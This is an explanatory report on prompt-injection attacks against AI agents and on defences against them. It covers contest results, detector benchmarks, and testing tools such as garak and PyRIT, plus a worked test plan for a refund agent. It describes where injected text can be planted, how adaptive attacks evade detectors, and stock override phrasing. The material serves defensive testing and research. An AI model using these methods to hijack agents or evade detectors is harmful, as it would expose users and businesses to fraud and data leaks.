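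The direction is clear, but the exact rates are less certain. Only 44 attacks in the sample had originally succeeded against Opus. The organizers ran each attack once per model, although many attacks failed when repeated even on the model where they had first worked. Participants could also adapt an attack from one model to another, so some of the attacks that succeeded against Opus may have started out on weaker models, which would help explain why they still worked there.

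Automated attacks also transferred poorly from weak models to strong ones. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tested attacks that a program had developed using the internals of Qwen3-4B on seven other models. They succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

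A fixed attack set collected from weak models can therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable. The 2,679 attacks now form a benchmark that is also a fixed set. Gray Swan keeps most of them private and plans new contests every quarter to keep the benchmark current. It also gives each partner developer the attacks on that developer's models, which is useful for training but makes later scores on the same attacks harder to interpret.

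### How far the Arena resembles a real attack

Arena participants had advantages that a real attacker usually lacks. The table compares these participants with AutoDojo's attacker and with a stranger who emails an assistant.

| | AutoDojo | Arena participant | Stranger sending an email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | The surrounding document and the desired action | The whole conversation and the exact action to trigger | The victim's address |
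| Sees | The number of successes | The agent's response | Perhaps the forwarded mail |
| Attempts | Six new versions per target | About 272,000 among 464 people | A few, before the user notices |

In other respects the Arena was harder for attackers. Participants could plant text in only one place and had to succeed within one turn, so they couldn't mislead the agent gradually. The organizers switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could and asked developers to turn off any extra safeguards. Reasoning may help a model resist, since attacks in the repeat tests succeeded against Kimi K2 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it. The Arena's rates therefore describe well-informed attacks on models largely without extended reasoning or extra safeguards, and a finished product could do better or worse.

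Effort was also uneven because participants chose which models and scenarios to attack. However, most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers was not clearly related to ASR. Participants saw the models under random false names, which limited the effect of reputation. This is reassuring because Anthropic, whose models were the hardest to break, had proposed the contest and commented on its design. Gray Swan sells tools for red-teaming and monitoring agents, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that every model is vulnerable.

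Gray Swan's previous large contest, in 2025, also tested indirect injection against agents with tools, but it didn't cover coding agents or agents that operate a computer. Results from both that contest and the Arena suggested that a model's resistance depends more on how the developer trained it than on its general ability. Their success rates aren't comparable, because the 2025 contest didn't require attackers to hide what they had done and would have counted an attack even if the agent openly reported it to the user.

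### When more attacks mean the same attack

In the Arena's benchmark, 63 of the successful attacks were near copies of a single text, all from one participant. Together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A count of successful attacks would include all 63, although a defender would learn about only one weakness from them.

That matters for training, because developers collect successful attacks and teach the model to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether the tool that finds more attacks also produces the safer model, using two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each tool attacked two small open models in AgentDyn's 560 scenarios, and the researchers retrained the models on the attacks that had worked. One training method rewarded the model for finishing the user task without doing the injected task, and the other had it imitate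 the steps it takes when there is no attack.

The researchers then attacked the retrained models in 40 AgentDojo scenarios, using one fixed attack and two adaptive programs with about 250 attempts per scenario. The table shows the highest of the three success rates, with the number of scenarios in brackets.

| Model and training | Attacks found by RL-Hammer | Attacks found by PISmith | ASR after RL-Hammer training | ASR after PISmith training |
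|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 4,282 | 7,132 | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 4,282 | 7,132 | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward | 1,671 | 1,783 | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 1,671 | 1,783 | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) |

PISmith found more attacks every time, but in three of the four setups it produced the weaker model. The samples are small, and three of the four gaps amount to one or two scenarios. On Llama, the two tools had found almost the same number of attacks, so those rows are weak evidence about the effect of having more. The only larger gap is in the first row, 19 scenarios against 11. If the two sets of runs were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 15, and the same model with the other training method gave the opposite result. The experiment is good evidence that more attacks don't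 guarantee a safer model, but it doesn't show that they make a model worse.

The researchers attribute this to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it can earn more reward by reusing it on other tasks. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that their tool could pass its variety check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

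To test the explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe the technique behind each successful attack. They then measured how well each collection's techniques accounted for a separate set of attacks that neither tool had produced. For both tools, the score stopped improving early, while the number of successful attacks kept growing. They haven't checked the language model's grades against human judgment, and they don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause.

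They also built a tool that earns extra reward when a successful attack uses a new technique. It found more attacks than either of the other tools, 8,299 on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama, and training on them gave the lowest ASR in all four setups, between 2.5% and 20.0%. A large collection therefore doesn't make training less effective if it is varied. Because this collection was both the largest and the most varied, the experiment can't fully separate the effects of size and variety.

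When a seller claims to have tested a product against "thousands of attacks", those could be thousands of rewordings of a few tricks. Help Net Security recommends asking how many distinct techniques the testers covered, how the agent did against an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its job. An attacker with that many attempts can succeed far more often than a fixed test suggests. In a study by He and colleagues, five fixed attacks, each run on 420 scenarios, succeeded 0.5% of the time on average against a version of Qwen3.6-27B that other researchers had hardened with a method called SecOPD. The stronger of two adaptive programs succeeded in 12 of 40 scenarios, or 30%. Some of the difference comes from the extra attempts, up to 248 per scenario, and from the choice of scenarios, since the 40 were ones where simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected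 model.

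## How well do detectors catch injected text?

Several of the defenses that *AutoDojo* tested screen text before the agent reads it. A developer can add such a detector to any model, including a closed one that outsiders can't retrain, without changing the rest of the agent. In their survey of defenses, Wang and colleagues found that text-level filters are efficient but offer no robust guarantee against sophisticated attacks. How well these filters work depends a good deal on what they examine.

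### What detectors look at

The detectors that need the least computing power are small classifiers, which a developer trains on texts labeled harmless or malicious. Meta's PromptGuard, ProtectAI's model and PIGuard all work this way. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, trained the detector now called PIGuard on about 61,000 harmless texts and 15,700 injections. PIGuard took 15 milliseconds to classify a text, while GPT-4o took nearly eight seconds. But these classifiers don't receive the user's request, so they have only the text to determine whether an instruction belongs there.

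A general language model can detect injected text without special training. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an off-the-shelf model such as GPT-4.1 to check whether a piece of data contains an injection and, if so, copy it out. A program then finds the copied words in the original, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them. The agent gets the rest. The detector can be the same model that attackers easily hijack when it works as an agent.

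DataFilter also deletes injections, but uses a model trained to do so. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to output a clean copy of the data. The model also receives the user's request, because some commands in the data are harmless, such as the items in an emailed to-do list. To create training examples, the researchers took 19,000 ordinary tasks and inserted the instruction from one task into the data of another, at the start, the end or a random point. They then trained the model to return the original data. They included untouched examples so that it would leave harmless data alone, and examples that break off midway because early versions tended to add a made-up ending after deleting an injection.

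DataSentinel looks for the effect of an injection instead of its wording. It gives a separate language model a secret string and tells it to repeat the string and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the string, the text has probably hijacked it, and DataSentinel flags the text. According to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WAInjectBench*, DataSentinel's developers trained the model against a simulated attacker that learned to evade detection. This made the model very easy to hijack, and therefore useful for detecting injections.

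Other detectors read a model's internal activity. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes Attention Tracker, which examines how much weight the model gives to different parts of its input, and PIShield, which examines the model's hidden states. Anthropic uses probes, small classifiers like those Ye and colleagues trained to study role confusion. All of these need access to the model's internals, so a customer can't add one to a closed model.

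### Tests on harmless text

A detector's test set needs harmless texts as well as attacks, and a careless choice of either can inflate the detector's score. If all the attacks are web comments and all the harmless texts are emails, a detector can score well by telling comments from emails. Liu and colleagues therefore drew attacks and harmless texts from the same categories. They also used the same captioning model to write malicious image captions and a set of harmless ones, so they could check that the detectors weren't reacting to the model's style.

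The tester also has to set a threshold. PromptGuard returns a probability that a text is malicious, and Wang, Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5. Most of PromptGuard's scores fall below 0.2 or above 0.8, so a slightly different threshold would change few classifications.

How well a detector works depends heavily on the attack. On InjecAgent, plain planted instructions hijacked a GPT-4o agent in 34.4% of cases without the PromptGuard detector and 33.8% with it. With an added stock phrase about disregarding earlier instructions, the rate was 38.6% without PromptGuard and 0.1% with it. PromptGuard had apparently learned to recognize the phrase, and it does little to stop attackers who leave it out.

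A detector that relies on such phrases will also flag harmless text that happens to contain them. Li and Liu call this over-defense, and they built a test for it called NotInject:

1. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless texts, and picked out words that ranked much higher among the attacks, such as "ignore".
2. A language model and then three people with security expertise removed words that had little to do with attacks, which left 113.
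3. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the words, 113 sentences of each kind.
4. The researchers checked all 339 sentences by hand.

Every sentence is harmless, so every alarm is a false positive. The table gives the 2024 results as the share of texts each detector judged correctly.

| Detector | NotInject | Other harmless texts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
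| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard caught nearly every attack, but it also flagged 336 of the 339 harmless sentences. Llama Guard 3 flagged only one of them and missed most attacks. A good NotInject score therefore means little without the share of attacks caught. (Meta has since replaced this PromptGuard with a second version, which Liu and colleagues and Wang, Chen and colleagues used.)

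To reduce over-defense in their own detector, Li and Liu fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens and retrained the detector from scratch with these texts added, which raised its NotInject score from 64.3% to 87.3%. However, GPT-4o-mini had also written the NotInject sentences in much the same way, so the improvement may be smaller on harmless text from other sources.

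Some guard models still wrongly flag more harmless sentences as the number of trigger words increases. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Granite's false positive rate rises from 1.8% on sentences with one trigger word to 10.6% on sentences with three. Qwen3Guard's rises from zero to 3.5%, while the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, raises no false alarms. These rates are a great improvement on 2024, but at a false positive rate of 3.5%, most alarms would still be false for an agent that reads thousands of harmless texts for every attack.

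### Eight defenses on one platform

Developers usually test a detector on attacks they choose themselves. PIArena, which Geng and colleagues published in April 2026, runs different defenses on the same tasks. In its main test, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, works without tools on 13 datasets of questions, summaries, document searches and code. The injected text is meant to make the model's answer include a phishing link, promote a product, falsely claim that the user's subscription has run out, or report an invented system failure.

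The fixed attack in the table combines several well-known tricks. For the optimized attack, a second copy of Qwen3-4B rewrites the planted text in ten styles. If none works, it revises the text, making it subtler if the defense caught it and more forceful if the model ignored it.

| Defense | Method | Clean utility | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, optimized attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 72% | 99% |
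| PromptGuard | Blocks flagged text | 66% | 25% | 92% |
| PIGuard | Blocks flagged text | 72% | 22% | 79% |
| DataSentinel | Blocks flagged text | 55% | 12% | 45% |
| Attention Tracker | Blocks flagged text | 15% | 0% | 1% |
| PromptArmor | Removes injections | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| DataFilter | Removes injections | 63% | 22% | 58% |
| PISanitizer | Removes injections | 74% | 4% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | Retrains the model | 58% | 7% | 21% |

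Clean utility here is an average of several kinds of score, some of which measure overlap with a reference answer, so even the undefended model gets only 74%.

No defense kept clean utility close to 74% while also keeping the optimized attack's ASR low. Attention Tracker stopped nearly every attack, but only because it blocked nearly everything. With no attack present, the model it protected scored zero on five of the 13 datasets. DataSentinel's 45% average combines two different failures. On four sets of short texts, it let harmless material through, but the optimized attack succeeded 78% to 84% of the time. On long documents, it blocked too much. In a task that required finding the right passage in a long text, no attack succeeded, but clean utility fell from 100% to 8%.

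PromptArmor's results in other tests are the hardest to reconcile with those its developers reported. The developers, Shi and colleagues, tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the guard. They measured a false positive rate of 0.56% and a miss rate of 0.13%, and no attack succeeded. In the same tests, ProtectAI's model wrongly flagged 28.4% of harmless tool results and missed 22.0% of injected ones, and DataSentinel missed 48.8%. Shi and colleagues also reported that PromptArmor withstood adaptive attacks.

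The tasks probably explain much of the difference. AgentDojo's injected tasks are usually unrelated to the user's request, such as a payment to a stranger. Geng and colleagues had a language model tailor each injected task to the surrounding document, and an advertisement in an article is harder to recognize as an injection. When they ran PromptArmor on AgentDojo, ASR was 6%, against 42% with no defense, which is much closer to the original result. The guard model also matters. Shi and colleagues found that the miss rate rose to 15.7% with GPT-3.5. PromptArmor's original figures are therefore credible for AgentDojo's familiar attacks but a poor guide to other tasks.

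Qwen3-4B is a weak model, but larger models did not reliably resist these tasks either. On one of the datasets, with no added defenses, the injected task in plain words succeeded 86% of the time against Qwen3-4B, 83% against Gemini 3 Pro, 70% against GPT-5 and 31% against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Detectors on web pages

WAInjectBench tests detectors on what a browser agent reads. Liu and colleagues collected 991 malicious texts from published attacks on web agents, along with 2,707 harmless comments, messages, captions and pieces of page text. None of the detectors in the table had been trained on attacks against web agents.

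| Detector | Malicious texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, using GPT-4o | 27.7% | 0.1% |
| DataSentinel | 18.2% | 1.1% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| Secret string, without DataSentinel's training | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Simple classifier | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Alarm if any of the five flags the text | 30.8% | 1.7% |

The detectors rarely raised false alarms, but even all five together missed more than two-thirds of the malicious texts. Two annotators agreed that 601 of these texts contained an explicit instruction. PromptArmor flagged about 46% of the 601 and none of the other 390, which were meant to mislead the agent through context, for instance with a form field for the user's personal details. When the researchers rewrote one group of attacks to remove the explicit instructions, PromptArmor flagged 36% of them, down from 70%.

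The detectors that use a threshold would still have performed poorly with a different one. Liu and colleagues calculated the chance that such a detector gives a random malicious text a higher score than a random harmless one. It was between 52% and 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on web attacks helped only with the attack in the training data. The simple classifier went from catching none of the malicious comments to catching 90%, but still caught none of the other attacks.

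Detection sometimes worked better on screenshots than on text. PromptArmor flagged fewer than 1% of the malicious texts placed in pop-up windows, because other text in the pop-up obscured the instructions they contained. GPT-4o flagged 75% of the same attacks when it saw a screenshot of the page. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better on both text and screenshots, since Shi and colleagues found that larger models generally made better guards.

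False alarms also add up over a page. The combination of all five detectors wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless comments and issue reports. Pages in that part of the test held an average of 6.7 such items, so Liu and colleagues estimate that the combination would flag about 15.5% of harmless pages if its errors are independent.

### When the alarm is right

A correct alarm can also keep the agent from finishing the user's task. In a test by He and colleagues, PromptGuard protected an agent running Qwen3-4B against a fixed attack that imitates the formatting of a conversation. PromptGuard cut ASR from 46.19% to 0.24%, but the agent finished only 16.19% of user tasks during the attack, about half of the 31.90% it finished with no detector. The researchers explain that the software discarded every tool result PromptGuard flagged, including the data the user needed. As in Dhouib and colleagues'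 test with Gemma, the loss appeared only under attack. With no attack, the agent finished 63.92% of tasks, slightly more than without PromptGuard.

Utility fell less with PIGuard. Over five fixed attacks, it reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 33.3% to 3.3% and utility under attack from 44.5% to 33.8%. In addition, He and colleagues trained a version of the model to ignore planted instructions while still using the data around them. This version finished 58.1% of user tasks, compared with 16.2% for the agent protected by PromptGuard in the same test.

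Removing only the injection sometimes avoids this loss. Shi and colleagues found that PromptArmor raised utility under attack on AgentDojo from 64% to 72%, because the agent could continue its task. But a filter can also delete text that the agent needs. On AgentDyn, Geng and colleagues measured a utility of 56% with no defense, 25% with DataFilter and 6% with PromptArmor. The filters probably removed some instructions that the agent should have followed.

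Anthropic's browser agent keeps the flagged text. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, when a probe detects a likely attack in a tool result, the software warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user before acting. A false alarm therefore does less harm than it would with PromptGuard, but a real attack stays in the agent's context.

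### Is a malicious email like a lie?

OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly argued different views on the value of scanning what an agent reads. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks swindlers use on people, and filters usually miss them. OpenAI considers spotting such an attack as hard as telling whether someone is lying, and the filter often lacks the context it would need to decide. OpenAI prefers to limit the damage an attack can do. One of its safeguards checks whether the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party and, if so, asks the user or blocks the transfer.

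OpenAI's evidence is one attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The planted text looked like a routine email about staffing, and it worked 50% of the time with one particular user request. This shows that a plausible email can fool the model, but OpenAI gives no figures for how many such emails a detector would miss.

Independent tests support OpenAI's argument better than the company's own example does. The detectors tested in WAInjectBench caught almost nothing that lacked an explicit instruction. Geng and colleagues planted false statements in documents that a model used to answer questions. The model gave the attacker's answer 81% of the time with no defense, 81% with PIGuard, 82% with PromptArmor, 78% with DataFilter and 74% with PromptGuard. DataSentinel lowered the rate to 44%. However, a false statement without an instruction isn't strictly a prompt injection.

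Anthropic said in November 2025 that it scans all untrusted content entering the model's context, and has since reported lower attack success with its safeguards on in several settings. For example, VentureBeat reported that safeguards reduced the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1% when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface. The evidence for the probes alone is weaker. In Anthropic's current browser test, the probes of November 2025 lowered ASR against Claude Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%. Newer models with newer probes had rates between zero and 0.3%, but those tests also included a classifier that checks each action against the user's request. The classifier may account for most of the reduction, and Opus 5 had an ASR of only 3.8% with neither safeguard.

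The two companies' claims are compatible because they concern different defenses. OpenAI's claim is about a filter that has to recognize an attack from the input, while Anthropic's results come from combining a trained model, probes and a check on actions. Despite their disagreement, the companies' products have similar defenses. OpenAI launched its Atlas browser with systems to detect and block attacks, and both companies check what the agent is about to do.

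They still disagree about how much scanning adds once the other protections are in place. Anthropic could measure this by running the same attacks with the action check on, once without the probes and once with them. It could also include attacks that contain no explicit instruction and report how often the probes flag harmless pages. Its announcement includes none of these results, and outsiders can't run the experiment.

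## What do testing tools for developers do, and what do they leave out?

A company that builds a support agent on someone else's model can attack the agent before customers do, though it can't repeat the model developer's internal tests. Free tools automate part of the attacking. The best known include garak from NVIDIA, PyRIT from Microsoft, Promptfoo (which OpenAI agreed to buy in March 2026), and Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute.

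### The common pipeline

A test with any of these tools follows roughly the same steps:

1. The tool connects to the target, which may be a bare model, a web address or a function in the team's own code.
2. It loads attacks from a stored collection or has a language model write new ones.
3. It sends the attacks, often several times each. Some run over several messages and change in response to the target's replies.
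4. A judge decides whether each attack succeeded.
5. The tool groups the results by type of attack and gives a rate for each group.

The projects use different names for the same parts.

| Part | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Generators | Targets | Targets | Models or agents |
| Attacks | Probes, buffs | Datasets, converters, attack strategies | Plugins, strategies | Datasets, solvers |
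| Judge | Detectors | Scorers | Graders | Scorers |

A garak "detector" is therefore a judge that reads the target's answers, and not a safeguard that screens text before an agent reads it.

garak comes closest to a ready-made scanner. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, version 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes, each a set of attacks aimed at one weakness. By default it runs every active probe and collects five replies to each prompt. Its probes for indirect injection put the planted text inside a single prompt, for example in a report that the model has to summarize. garak counts a success when the reply contains a particular phrase, so, like SEP, these probes don't test an agent's actions.

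A separate garak probe, Agent Breaker, attacks agents through their tools. A second language model analyzes each tool, writes an attack, and makes up to five attempts in fresh conversations, revising the attack after each failure. But the probe is off by default, and it places its attacks in the conversation, not in a document that the agent reads.

PyRIT is a library of parts, and the team has to write the program that joins them. *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship*, a post on Microsoft's Azure blog by vsriramdas (2026), lists more than 53 datasets, 70 converters that reword or encode prompts, and 20 scorers. PyRIT also has an attack type for planted text, according to the review site AppSec Santa.

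In May 2026 Microsoft released RAMPART, a tool built on PyRIT for testing agents during development. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes RAMPART's tests for text planted in documents, emails and tickets as its most mature. Because an agent may behave differently each time, RAMPART can repeat a test and apply a rule to the whole set of results.

To use Promptfoo, a team writes a configuration file that lists a target, the kinds of weakness to test and the attack methods to use. Webster and D'Angelo report in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used it by the time of the sale. In June 2026 OpenAI began winding down its own Evals product and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement, for agents as well as simpler applications.

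Inspect is a general framework for writing evaluations, for security and other uses. The tester supplies the tasks, the agent and the scoring rule, and Inspect can run the agent's tools inside isolated containers. A companion collection of ready-made tests includes a version of AgentDojo. Inspect suits a team that wants to build its own simulated environment, but doing so takes more work than starting a scan.

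### Testing an agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop has an agent that reads support tickets, looks up orders, answers customers and issues refunds. An employee asks it to work through the queue. The shop's policy allows the agent to refund up to $100 within 30 days of purchase, and only to the card used to pay.

The attacker here is a customer. Anyone with an account can open a ticket, see the agent's reply and check whether money arrives, so this attacker gets much better feedback than the stranger in the inbox example. Under MetaPI's ownership rule, a customer whose text tells the agent to waive the 30-day limit is making an injection, because only the shop may give that order. Lying about a missing parcel counts as fraud instead.

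The team first lists the harmful actions the agent could take with its tools, then the places where a customer can write text that the agent will read.

| Injected task | One place for the planted text | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Refund an order after the 30-day limit | The ticket | A refund for that order |
| Refund more than the customer paid | An attached receipt | A refund above the recorded price |
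| Send another customer's refund to the attacker | The delivery note on an order | A refund to the wrong account |
| Reveal another customer's address | An earlier message in the thread | The address in an outgoing reply |
| Close other customers' complaints | The name on the attacker's account | A change to someone else's ticket |

The attacker wrote the delivery note and the account name, but they are easy to overlook because they reach the agent through its order lookup and so look like the shop's own data.

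The test needs a copy of the shop with invented customers, a working order database and a refund tool that writes to a dummy ledger. After each run, a program compares the ledger and the tickets with what they should contain. Checking only the agent's reply isn't enough, because the agent may fail to mention a refund it made or report one it never made.

Trying all five injected tasks in all five places gives 25 combinations. Running each with three employee requests makes 75 scenarios, and 10 attempts at each makes 750 runs. The requests can range from "answer this ticket" to "deal with everything in the queue", because *AutoDojo* found that vaguer requests were easier to exploit. An attacking program should revise each attempt after seeing the last reply, as a customer could. The number of attempts should also match what the shop allows, so 10 are too few if one account can open 50 tickets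 before anyone notices.

If attacks succeed in none of the 75 scenarios, the 95% upper confidence limit on their success rate in similar scenarios is still about 3.9%. This limit is optimistic because scenarios that share an injected task aren't fully independent.

Alongside the attacks, the team might run 100 harmless tickets. Most would be routine, including some valid refund requests and some claims that the agent should decline. A few should resemble attacks, such as a customer who writes "ignore my last message, the parcel came", or one who forwards a suspicious email and asks whether the shop sent it. An agent that refuses all refunds would pass every attack test on the refund tool but fail the tickets with valid refund requests. The team should also put an honest ticket in the queue beside each attack, to see whether the agent still handles the honest one.

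The team should also give the agent each injected task as a legitimate instruction from the shop, as testers can with AgentDojo. This helps them tell whether the agent resisted the injection or just couldn't do the task.

### What should block the release?

For this agent, a single refund to the wrong person, refund outside the policy or leaked address should block the release. The model doesn't have to be perfect, because the refund tool can itself check the date, the amount and the card, whatever the model outputs. A wrong refund therefore means that one of those checks is faulty, and the team should fix it before trying to make the model harder to trick.

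No simple check can tell whether the agent has closed a complaint for a good reason, so the shop has to accept some rate of failure. The harm is small if customers can reopen their tickets. The shop might block a release when more than 1% of injection attempts succeed. It should also set a minimum for harmless tickets, for instance that the agent handles at least 95 of the 100 correctly, and discard the result if many runs crash.

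The team has to choose the number of runs beforehand, because a rule that allows no successful attacks is easier to pass with a shorter test. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, an agent would get through all 750 runs without a failure 47% of the time. A team that reran a failed test once would pass 72% of the time. Every attack that has worked should therefore go into a permanent set, which the team runs several times after each fix.

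That set is small enough to run whenever someone changes the code. The full test can wait for a release, a new model, or a new tool or source of data. Microsoft suggests adding the test for a new tool in the same code change as the tool itself. RAMPART can also help after an attack. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI red team, told CyberScoop that it had cut the time needed to reproduce a flaw, find variants and retest the fix from a week to hours (*Meet Rampart and Clarity, Microsoft’s new red team combo AI agents*).

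### A scan of the chat box

The sample scan in vsriramdas's post is much easier to set up. Its configuration names one function that passes a message to the agent. The scanner takes requests from two stored collections, one about illegal activity and the other HarmBench, a general benchmark of harmful requests. It sends some as single messages and others through conversations that gradually escalate, and it includes encoded and translated versions. A language model scores the replies, and the scanner sorts the findings into OWASP's categories.

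If the shop ran this scan, the support agent would receive hundreds of hostile messages as though customers had typed them, and it would probably refuse most of them. But the scan would not put any attacks in delivery notes, and its judge would not check the ledger. The agent could therefore get a perfect score and still be tricked into paying a stranger.

The limits come from the configuration as much as from PyRIT. vsriramdas notes that teams can add their own prompts and attack types. They can also change the function that connects the scanner to the agent. The function could write the attack into a dummy ticket instead of passing it on as a message. It would then ask the agent to process the queue, and would return the reply with any new ledger entries. The same approach should work with garak, which can connect to a Python function. The tool then supplies the attacks, repeats them and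 reports the results, but the shop has to build the simulated environment itself.

Without such additions, PyRIT can't monitor what an agent does. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a joint project with OWASP's AI Exchange, found that it evaluates a model's written responses, not tool calls or changes in the agent's state. The review rates PyRIT's support for testing whole agents at 40% but doesn't explain how it calculated the figure. It also criticizes the lack of an official attack library, which is hard to reconcile with the 53 datasets in vsriramdas's post. The review and the post may be referring to different kinds of material, because the datasets the post names are mostly collections of harmful requests, which are of little use for testing refunds.

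### Do the judges get it right?

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, tested garak's judges by comparing their labels with those of a language model, Grok-4.1, on the same replies. They ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models and collected about 23,000 replies. Each reply was labelled by Grok-4.1 and by garak's default judge for that category, usually a rule that looks for certain words. The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 categories, including six where they disagreed on more than half.

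To find out which judge was right, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the replies from those 22 categories. The default judges' labels matched GPT-5.2's 72% of the time, and Grok's matched 89% of the time. Most of the worst results were unrelated to injection.

| Attack category | Default judge | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text planted in a document | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Direct injection from a 2022 attack set | 79.7% | 91.0% |
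| Encoded instructions | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Requests for malware | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| False claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |

Phrase matching works fairly well for garak's planted-text tests, where the planted text asks for a particular phrase, but badly for tests of false claims, which the model should correct. A team can keep phrase matching for some categories and replace it in others. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% when the researchers replaced 17 of the judges, and replacing all of them added $5.25 to the cost of a scan. The planted-text category made up nearly half of the text the new judge processed, but using the new judge there improved accuracy by two percentage points.

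These percentages measure agreement with GPT-5.2, not with people. One of the researchers labeled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. But two language models may make the same mistakes, which would make Grok look more accurate than it is. The study used garak 0.13.2, several releases behind the current one, and didn't compare garak with other tools on the same target. Erez and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of open-source scanners by Brokman and colleagues, which also reported errors by the scanners' judges.

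The garak project now compares judges with labeled examples and publishes the results, although its *Detector Quality Metrics* notes that some judges have no scores yet. Agent Breaker's judge is a language model that reads only what the agent wrote. By default, garak uses the same model, gpt-oss-120b, to write the attacks and grade them. For the support agent, checking the ledger would be much better than relying on this judge.

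Promptfoo recommends giving a model judge specific rules for passing and failing instead of asking it whether a reply is "harmful". Its article *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* describes Promptfoo's built-in judges as tuned on millions of outputs but gives no error rates for them. Promptfoo also advises running the test prompts without an attack method. If many "succeed" anyway, the prompts or the judge are faulty.

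### Old attacks and misleading scores

Many of these tools' attacks are public, so developers may have trained their models to resist them. garak's guide to prompt injection still demonstrates the tool with PromptInject, an attack set Perez and Ribeiro released in 2022. Resisting it is a very low bar for a model in late 2026, though a failure would be worth knowing about. garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo all address this problem by including attacks that adapt to the target. Promptfoo also tracks more than 400 papers on attacks and adds the methods it finds most effective. But teams that run a tool with its default settings may miss these attacks, including Agent Breaker.

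Results also vary widely within a category. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, contains garak results for the open model Kimi-K2. When the planted text was in a passage to translate, the model passed 55 of 256 tests, an ASR of 78.5%. When the planted text was among facts about the Eiffel Tower, the model passed 215 of 256, an ASR of 16.0%. Both tests belong to the same family of injection probes, and reporting only their average, 47%, would hide this difference.

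A testing tool's report can show a result beside every heading on OWASP's list, including "prompt injection", when the tool has only run some attacks under each. A manager may wrongly conclude that the agent is protected against every risk on the list. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from China Mobile, proposes a benchmark that divides results further, into 55 separate pass rates. Only a few of these involve planted text, which is the main danger for an agent that mostly reads tickets.

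garak's documentation is candid about the limits of its scores. To the question of whether the results have scientific validity, garak's *FAQ* answers "No", and adds that scores from different probes can't be compared. The tool does grade each result against those of other recent models, which gives a rough sense of what is normal. But as garak's *Calibration* points out, a model can get an excellent relative score and a poor absolute one if the other models did badly too.

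A pass mark means little without the number of tests. The sample scan by vsriramdas blocks a release if there is any critical finding or if the agent resists 70% of attacks or fewer. An agent that resisted 8 out of 10 attacks, with no critical finding, would pass, but the exact 95% confidence interval for its true resistance rate runs from 44% to 97%.

garak has largely dealt with this. According to garak's *Reporting*, it adds a 95% confidence interval to any success rate based on at least 30 results, and it also reports ASR at k, under the name hit@k. The intervals assume a perfect judge unless garak has measured that judge's errors. They also come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results. If no attack succeeded, every new sample contains no successes either, so an ordinary bootstrap gives an interval from 0% to 0%. After a clean result, the upper limit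 used for the refund agent is a better guide.

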